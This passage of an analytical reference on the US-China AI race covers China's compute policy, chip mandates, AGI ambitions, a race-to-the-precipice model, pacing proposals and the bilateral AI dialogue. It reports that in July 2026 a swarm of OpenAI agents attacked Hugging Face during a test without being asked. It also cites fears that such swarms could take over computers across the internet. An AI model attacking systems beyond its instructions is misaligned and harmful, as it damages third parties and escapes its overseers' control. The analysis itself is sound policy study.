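"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is the policy that most resembles the American infrastructure argument. Beijing outlined it in May 2021 as a national system of computing hubs. Most users live in eastern China, while the west has spare land and cheaper energy. *The Race to Power AI* (Pochelyntsev, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that building and running a data centre in the west costs 50% to 70% as much as in the east. The government therefore wants training and storage to move west, and services that need an instant response to stay near their users.

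The Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America's hidden arms race with China* calls the policy a cornerstone of Xi Jinping's ambition to dominate AI. The dates don't fit this claim well, because officials outlined the policy 18 months before ChatGPT, when data centres mostly stored files and ran ordinary software. The policy does suit AI training, which needs a lot of power and little contact with users, but some of the early AI centres sat partly idle.

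Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, shows how the policy works in practice. It is about 300 kilometres from Beijing, so a signal can travel between them by optical fibre in under two milliseconds. In late August 2026, Ulanqab and its larger neighbour Hohhot signed agreements for 13 projects worth 136.1 billion yuan ($20.3 billion), Li reports. The companies involved include ByteDance's cloud business, the chip designer Cambricon and the battery maker CATL. The projects cover computing centres, chip testing, equipment factories and "token factories", which are data centres for running models. DeepSeek's planned site with 160,000 Huawei chips is also in Inner Mongolia.

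These sums are large for two provincial cities but not by American standards. At the American cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt, $20.3 billion would buy roughly half a gigawatt of computing equipment, and some of the money is for factories. Li compares the Chinese approach with GW Ranch in Texas, where Amazon is developing a data centre with its own 7.65-gigawatt gas plant.

The two cities appeal to the companies because they have wind and solar power. The companies want to put their chips beside this cheap generation and send any surplus electricity through the national grid. But the chips also run at night and when the wind drops, so the sites need power from the grid, much of which still comes from coal. Coal generates about 70% of the electricity that Chinese data centres use, according to the International Energy Agency figures that Pochelyntsev quotes.

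Li reports an official projection that China's computing centres of all kinds, which used about 170 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, will use around 800 by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's matching projection for the United States is 649 TWh. These add up to about 1,450 TWh, yet the International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use only about 950. Either the three bodies count different things or at least one of the national projections is much too high.

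### The order to use Chinese chips

Chinese officials summoned NVIDIA in the summer of 2025 over alleged security risks in its chips, which the company denied. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, predicted that Beijing would ban foreign chips from government and defence purchases. Reuters reported in November 2025 that regulators had gone further and ordered all new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case about sites further along.

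Following the order is expensive for training, where Huawei's chips need about 3.4 times as much money and electricity as NVIDIA's, but fairly cheap for answering users' questions. Local governments cover some of the difference. The Financial Times reported the same month that Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. Even at half price, a site that needs 3.4 times the electricity pays 1.7 times as much for it as one with NVIDIA's chips. Cheap power in western China is therefore partly a subsidy for the country's chip industry.

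Developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai also have to compete with state-funded centres for supply. The centres must now buy from the same few Chinese factories, which can't meet demand.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, apparently described the shortage to investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. Bloomberg (2026) hadn't verified it, but *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (Li Lei and Wen Menghua, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek investor confirmed it. Software transcribed the recording, and the Chinese business site Huxiu warned when it published a copy that names and numbers may be wrong. According to ifeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 NVIDIA H-series chips. He put the company 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the compute.

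That is close to what we would expect from compute alone. At the growth rates used earlier in this reference, a 20-to-one compute disadvantage means a lag of 13 months, or 16 if efficiency gains arrive six months late. Evaluators put DeepSeek's V4 Pro only about eight months behind. Liang may have been allowing for unreleased American models, and he was also asking investors for money. He saw no lasting problem with software for Chinese chips and said production was the bottleneck.

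Despite these drawbacks, Beijing gets a supply of chips that Washington can't cut off. The November 2026 rental rule threatened Moonshot's access to the foreign chips it trains on, which made the trade-off look better than it had a year earlier.

### Is anyone in China sprinting to superintelligence?

The story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance over other countries is "the most dangerous fiction", according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge. He concludes that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In a longer extract in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

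One of his co-authors sets out much of the evidence in Transformer. AI Plus never mentions AGI, and the state's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies in which no one won by being first. The government has not pooled the country's computing power for a single effort. Private funding is also much scarcer than in the United States. Z.ai raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and share sale, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

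Some prominent scientists doubt the American approach altogether. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, argues that true AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world. If he is right, training on text in giant data centres won't be enough to reach it.

ChinaTalk presented the same dispute in April 2025 as a dialogue between a sceptic and someone who believes China is sprinting towards AGI. The believer quotes Liang as saying, "Our destination is AGI," and cites Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, who called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Gao Wen, who runs a state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the party newspaper that China was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and described the technology as a commanding height in competition between great powers. The Bank of China promised the industry 1 trillion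 yuan, about $140 billion, over five years.

Sceptics respond mostly by questioning the scale and purpose of China's efforts. The bank's funding comes to $28 billion a year, and some of it goes to robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. When the industry ministry funded "AGI" projects, it asked for data centres of 1,024 GPUs and listed the projects alongside the metaverse. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", though those who believe China is racing can dismiss that as diplomacy.

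Alibaba offers evidence for both sides. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI the company's ultimate goal and committed more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) to cloud and AI equipment over three years. But his stated reason is commercial. He argues that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. The plan's annual spending, about $17.5 billion, was also less than a quarter of what Amazon invested in 2024.

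ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case, particularly about the government. The evidence for the believer's case has since improved. In the leaked transcript, Liang expects today's agents to be followed by models that learn continually, and then by a "singularity" in which a model develops its own next version. He says DeepSeek will work only on this path and leave video generation to others. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds similar ideas among company founders, academics and scientists close to the state. These views are very close to the American idea of a race to self-improving AI.

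The state has also become more involved in these companies. In May 2026 its chip investment fund, the Big Fund, was due to help lead DeepSeek's first outside financing, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026). Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and as a national champion the state is expected to support. But it also found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. When Liang says "AGI", people in Washington may picture something much more ambitious than most of his competitors do.

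### What would tell the two readings apart?

China would want power plants, chip factories and large data centres for either a sprint or a policy of wide use, so they are poor evidence of which it is pursuing. Choices that would differ between the two are more useful evidence.

| Choice | In a sprint | In China by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips | Take every advanced chip on offer | Beijing discouraged purchases of H200s |
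| Location of compute | A few huge training sites | Many hubs, with some large clusters starting to appear |
| State money | Mostly for the leading developers | Spread across many industries, with a stake in DeepSeek |
| Best models | Kept secret | Several released for anyone to download |

Beijing's response to the H200s is probably the best evidence that China is not running the same race. It put Huawei ahead of getting the chips immediately, while a government that expected superintelligence to settle everything within two or three years would have wanted the chips first. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about the United States, which would hardly have offered China the chips if it were sprinting consistently.

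The second row is changing. ChinaTalk's sceptic said in 2025 that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, but by 2026 the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou had that many. Its chips may be slow, and it serves as a node in a national computing network, so it looks more like a shared facility than a site for one secret training run. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would be a clearer sign of change, because a single developer would control it.

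China's openness is weaker evidence than it looks that the country is running a different race. Xi called for open-source development at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and a country about to win everything wouldn't give away its best model. But a company in second place has good commercial reasons to publish its models, since this attracts developers who might otherwise ignore it. Openness would be stronger evidence if it continued after a Chinese model took the lead. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether Xi's commitment will hold, and one of its scenarios is full nationalisation.

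None of these signs can fully separate what China wants to do from what it is able to do. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that a strategy of spreading AI suits the country's strengths, such as its factories, industrial data and many mid-level engineers. A government short of chips would choose that strategy whether or not it believed in superintelligence. If Chinese factories solve their memory problem and Beijing still spreads its computing power around, Ó hÉigeartaigh's case will be much stronger.

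### Does wide use matter more than the best model?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has given the fullest argument that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, more than by inventing it first or dominating one new industry. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) bases this on earlier industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools in far more kinds of factory, which it could do because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.

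People often cite this argument as a reason to think China is winning, but Ding thinks China has been better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that the United States is currently better placed to spread AI. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) cites its own expert William Matthews for the opposite view, that China is well placed to put new technology to use at scale, both at home and in developing countries.

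Some of this can be checked against the figures below. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics. The download shares come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), which uses data from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The user figures come from China's official internet survey and research published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

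| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | 295,000 | 34,000 |
| Share of open-weight model downloads, year to August 2025 | 17% | 16% |
| People using generative AI, mid-2025 | 515 million, or 37% of the population | 55% of adults aged 18 to 64 |

China leads in robots, with more than half of the world's installations that year. But it also has far more factory workers than America, so its lead per worker is smaller, and most industrial robots repeat fixed movements without anything like a modern AI model. Still, the figure is good evidence that Chinese factories adopt automation quickly, which should help if AI becomes useful on the factory floor.

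The lead in downloads was narrow. Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model, and they leave out closed models such as ChatGPT, which people use without downloading. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American programmers took up new open models at similar rates just after release, but use then kept growing in China and levelled off earlier in the United States. They also found that scientists in the two countries worked with Chinese models about equally often, and that American patents almost never mention these models, although researchers at American companies use them in published work. Companies may be using Chinese models but not want to say so in a legal document.

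The two countries are closer in everyday AI use than the table suggests. The Chinese rate includes children and pensioners in the population, while the American rate doesn't. China has roughly 900 million people aged 18 to 64. If all 515 million users were in that group, its rate would be about 57%, slightly above the American figure. Some users are younger or older, so the group's actual rate is lower, and the United States was probably a little ahead in mid-2025.

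China leads in robots and was slightly ahead in open models, but there is no sign that it leads in using AI more generally. Ding's argument is about productivity over decades, which none of these figures measures. A country could have 500 million people using chatbots for tasks like finding recipes and still see very little gain in productivity.

### If the goals differ

China's electricity advantage, the "electron gap", helps more with using AI widely than with building the best model. Chinese chips waste far less electricity answering questions than training models, so cheap power in Ulanqab could make Chinese AI services cheaper, at home and abroad, without making any Chinese model better. China would still need enough chips to run those services, so export controls could limit wide use too, but controls that cover only the best training chips would leave out some of the chips it needs.

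If the contest is about using AI, the American case for building data centres quickly is an ordinary commercial one: firms need compute to serve their customers. More data centres wouldn't stop China from putting AI into its factories, or help an American hospital that hasn't worked out how to use the technology. The passage on slow adoption in the White House's action plan would therefore deserve more attention than the one on power plants.

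The argument is fully urgent only if someone in China is trying to build self-improving AI and could do it soon. Liang is trying, but if the transcript is right, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips in May 2026, around 1% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. On these numbers, if an American data centre were delayed by a year, its owner would be more likely to lose the lead to another American company than to DeepSeek.

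Beijing could change its mind, and its published plans might not show it. But acting on the decision would take time, because Beijing would have to gather scarce chips from many hubs and owners into a few sites, or wait for Huawei to make more. Large clusters under a single developer's control would be hard to hide, so American officials would probably have some months of warning.

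## Does a race justify moving faster or regulating less?

A race with China gives the United States good reasons to repair its software and protect its AI models quickly, but it's a weak reason to drop safety rules. Testing and security rules would probably shorten the US lead, which has mostly been four to eight months, by days or weeks. Rules that make companies wait would shorten it more, and the dispute is over how much waiting the lead allows. People who want a bigger lead before requiring companies to wait rarely say how big it has to be.

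### The case for urgency

The most concrete reason to hurry is to defend against hacking. Both attackers and defenders can use a model that finds serious flaws in common software. If American companies get such a model months before Chinese ones, banks and utilities can repair many of their systems in that time, which would be worthwhile even if nobody ever won the race. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that the American think tank IAPS expects a Chinese model on a par with Anthropic's Claude Mythos by February 2027.

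The military case depends on a much larger lead. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that a country with superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, either by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist they cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods, and others expect espionage to erase the advantage quickly.

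Automated AI research could produce a lead that large if the follower couldn't copy the gains. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways of slowing automated AI development. By contrast, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

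The last part of the case is about who would hold this power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and that its government already runs a high-tech surveillance state, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that repression at home doesn't make a country a threat abroad, and notes that Amodei himself expects Chinese people to suffer most from it. That criticism of the inference is fair, but a government has reason to worry about a rival with a decisive weapon even without proof of hostile intent.

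The case for urgency needs some reason to think the weapon would be decisive. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. It is not obvious how a seven-month lead in ordinary models could have those effects. The full case for urgency therefore depends on self-improving AI, which is also the most dangerous kind to rush.

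### A model of two rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams that can trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks the rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

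Suppose there are two teams, both know everything, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can just beat it by dropping its own safety slightly below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore holds back as long as:

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the follower still holds back. That level is the capability gap divided by enmity (Δ ÷ e), or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, Δ is 0.3. At maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is therefore 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

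| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |

In the formula, halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, so someone who fears an AI disaster might care about relations with Beijing as much as about chips. The percentages aren't forecasts, since the scale for capability is arbitrary.

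The result also depends on what the teams know. If their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the formulas give these average risks for two teams:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has less reason to take risks. When both teams know they are close, the leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity is lower, knowing both teams' capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win.

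### Do the United States and China fit the model?

The assumption of a shared disaster fits well if the worry is losing control of AI. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. Such damage would affect both countries, whoever built the agents.

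The assumption of a single prize fits less well. In the model, the race ends when one team builds its AI. That describes a race to self-improving AI if the first system keeps extending its lead, but not competition between companies that release a new system every few months and soon lose the top place.

A two-team model fits this race badly, because the leader's safety depends on its distance from the nearest rival, and an American company's nearest rival is usually another American company. Amodei puts the gap between leading American laboratories at a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). More teams also make the race more dangerous. With full information and maximum enmity, the model's average risk is 83% for five teams and 67% for two. American companies presumably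 dislike one another's success less than China's, which should reduce the risk. But a longer lead over China won't make any of them more careful if they are still racing each other.

The model also treats the teams' capabilities as independent, but Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones. If American companies sped up or slowed down, Chinese companies would to some extent do the same.

Finally, in the model, more safety always means slower development. Amodei disputes this. He says Anthropic has started a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and customers and rivals then copy them. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pushes others to race towards superintelligence and could set the same example from second place.

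### How much slowing can the lead pay for?

In his September essay, Amodei proposes "pacing", in which companies would keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

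He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. So he wants the lead to be as large as possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports doing this through chip controls, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation.

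The argument is that the United States can use its lead to slow down. Suppose the lead is seven months and China keeps going at full speed. The United States could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before China caught up. Either way it gets seven extra months, which is less than the year or two that Amodei wants. Tighter chip controls could plausibly extend the lead to a year, though at recent rates of progress that would require about 15 times China's training compute. A second year would almost certainly require China to slow down too.

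This budget is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that China's pace wouldn't change. If American companies published and released less, Chinese companies would have less to follow, and some of their progress would slow as well.

In Amodei's plan, widening the lead is also in tension with reaching an agreement with Beijing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. In the race model, greater enmity can outweigh the safety gained from a larger lead. If the leader's advantage grows from 0.3 to 0.4 but enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

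Trump accepts that America leads but draws the opposite conclusion. In September he put the lead at a year or more and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By Amodei's reasoning, a lead that long would give the United States more room to slow down. The two men disagree about how to use a lead, so measuring it better wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

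Anthropic has since given up some of its lead to improve security and alignment. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He also asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety research.

The six-week delay is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but it may not shorten the US lead at all, because other American companies kept going. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A legal waiting period would apply to all American companies, so it would shorten the national lead more, though by less than the 60 to 90 days each model had to wait, because companies could continue their research with older models while they waited.

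### Would any lead be large enough?

Zilan Qian doubts that a race justifies moving faster or regulating less. In a December 2026 article for ChinaTalk, she writes that several people told her on a trip to Washington that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with pacing AI development. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development.

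According to her, people keep worrying even when news about the lead is good because they also worry about other Chinese advantages. She names six. Talent, electricity and data are ingredients of AI, while commercialisation, open-weight models and diffusion (the spread of AI through the economy) concern its use.

Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Despite the worry that Chinese researchers are going home, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top American AI researchers that year. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

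This is good evidence against a mass return, but it doesn't measure how many talented graduates never left China. DeepSeek's small staff can also support either side, because a company that stays within a year of the frontier with so few people is using them well.

Qian acknowledges that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but says that China has less per person, that its industry uses almost two-thirds of the supply, and that chips are the real constraint. Only the last point matters much, because electricity per person is a poor guide to how many data centres a country could choose to run.

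Chinese and American laboratories pretrain on much the same, mostly Western, internet, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and platforms such as WeChat block outside software from collecting their content. This weakens the argument that mass surveillance and a closed internet give Chinese companies data that others can't get. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, needs specialised data, and Qian calls China's industry for producing it very young. She quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute rose from 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026. If that's right, raw surveillance footage is becoming less useful for frontier models.

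People who worry about use accept that America leads at the frontier but think China is better at something else, so a slowdown would take away America's only edge. Wu (2026), in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?*, argues that cheap, good-enough Chinese models are reducing the profits from expensive American ones. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing to a cheaper, open alternative. There is some evidence for this. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face (existing models that someone had trained further) were based on Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

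Qian argues that many of these advantages aren't critical to progress at the frontier, and that people mistake ambitions for achievements and assume single examples are typical. She is right that downloads don't make anyone's next model better. But a slowdown could still hurt American companies' profits, much more than it would hurt national security. These companies charge more because their models are better, and a cheap Chinese model becomes more attractive as that difference shrinks.

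The headlines of 2026 support Qian's point about perception. On 22 July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, although Kimi K3 was then about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. In mid-September, the Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) said China appeared to be erasing the lead, but by late November the gap had widened again.

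Still, Qian's evidence doesn't fully support her strongest claim. People who can't say today how large a lead would be enough might be satisfied with one later, and Anthropic slowed down a little without waiting for a larger lead. Her argument suggests a useful test for anyone who wants to get ahead first. They could state the lead they need in months, say whose index will measure it, and commit in advance to the rules they would accept once they reached it.

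### The bomber and missile gaps

The United States has overestimated a rival in an arms race before. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet Union flew the same few heavy bombers more than once past foreign observers, who counted a much larger force. The United States soon expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred heavy bombers by about 1960, and some estimates were as high as 800. The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 by then.

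Photographs from American U-2 spy planes began to correct the overestimate in July 1956, showing few of the bombers at Soviet airfields. Congress had meanwhile added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget. The United States built 744 B-52 bombers in all, although it would have built many of them anyway.

Fear of a missile gap followed the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. An intelligence estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. A new estimate in September 1961, based partly on satellite photographs, put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and the true number was probably four. The United States already had several dozen. It went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in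 1967 that with better information the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal.

Much of the error came from assuming that Soviet factories would build as many missiles as they could. Claims about Chinese electricity invite a similar mistake, because power plants show how much computing China could run if it had the chips. Unlike the missile gap estimates, which measured the right thing inaccurately, the electron gap figures are roughly accurate, but electricity isn't China's main constraint.

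The comparison fails in other ways. Photographs could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had. AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show how good the models inside it are. But anyone can download and test many of China's best models, and nothing similar was possible in 1958. Data centres are also useful without a rival, so building too many would waste less than building too many missiles.

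A rival is sometimes as strong as it looks, or stronger. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before the date the CIA had thought most likely, and it passed the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970, perhaps partly because of the American build-up of the 1960s. Fear of a gap that doesn't exist can therefore help start a race, which is one of the dangers Rendall and colleagues see in American talk about AI.

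### The race as an argument against regulation

American officials usually make the argument in general terms. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump says "whoever wins AI wins" and opposes a slowdown because he thinks America must keep its lead. In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". On the same programme, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is second and "trailing substantially". The administration has also promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

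One reply is that safety rules impose too small a burden to decide a race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says their effect is so small that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt America's position.

A rough calculation supports this for rules that cost money. Suppose a testing requirement takes 5% of an American company's compute, and effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year. The delay is 12 × ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln 15, or about 0.23 months, which is about a week. A rule that took 10% would cause a delay of about two weeks. Some rules could even lengthen the lead. A law requiring companies to guard their models against theft, for example, would slow China more than the United States.

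The calculation doesn't cover rules that forbid work for a time. A 90-day ban on training would delay a company by 90 days however rich it was. The race is therefore a better argument against long mandatory delays than against testing, reporting or security rules, and politicians who cite it against regulation in general ignore that distinction. Data-centre permits are a largely separate question, because they can be decided faster without making any model less safe.

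Another reply is that China regulates too. The host of Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* says the belief that China will never slow down shapes much of American policy and company strategy, and has heard it even from technical staff at leading laboratories. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin rejects that belief in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

There is some evidence for Graylin's view. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Companies must still run many tests before a release. This shows that Beijing will slow its own companies when it thinks something important is at stake. It isn't evidence that Beijing would accept similar delays for safety, because most of the testing concerns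 political content and other censorship. Sheehan also thinks Beijing is set up to deal with new threats, such as AI-enabled hacking, about as smoothly as a country can.

Beijing hasn't settled how far to restrict open-weight models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi's July 2026 speech called for openness but also for stronger risk awareness and for AI that is secure and controllable. Chinese law gives equal weight to development and security, and officials insist on having both even where the two conflict.

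Some objections to AI rules would apply even if China had no AI industry. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei's plan depends on trusting the regulator, and that rules for frontier companies let the current leaders keep competitors out. These could be good reasons to write the law differently.

Proposals in Washington range widely. Amodei wants independent tests and wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but he rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Fist and Khan, from the Institute for Progress, propose steps now that would let the government slow automated research later if it has to, and that would do little harm if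 the fears prove exaggerated. Their approach fits the uncertainty best because it doesn't require deciding now how large the lead must be.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI and to create a channel for AI incidents, but neither promised to slow down. Their negotiators had already discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington for three days, and both sides announced the results on 26 September.

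The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording.

The dialogue covers risks and benefits, while the separate incident channel is meant to keep serious incidents from escalating. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that it also left open which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Those details matter because if a swarm of American agents accidentally attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing would need to know within hours that nobody in Washington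 had ordered it.

The dialogue was due to meet by November, when Trump and Xi also planned to meet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. As of early December, it isn't clear whether the AI meeting took place or what it produced.

A working channel could be useful even if the two sides don't trust each other. Either side could warn the other about an accident without revealing how capable its models are, which avoids the problem that open information causes in the race model. A warning would also reduce the risk that one government mistakes an accident for an attack. Slowing down together is much harder, because each side would have to check what the other was training. Trump has ruled out that kind of openness for now, saying that a country in the lead shouldn't open its AI to its rival.
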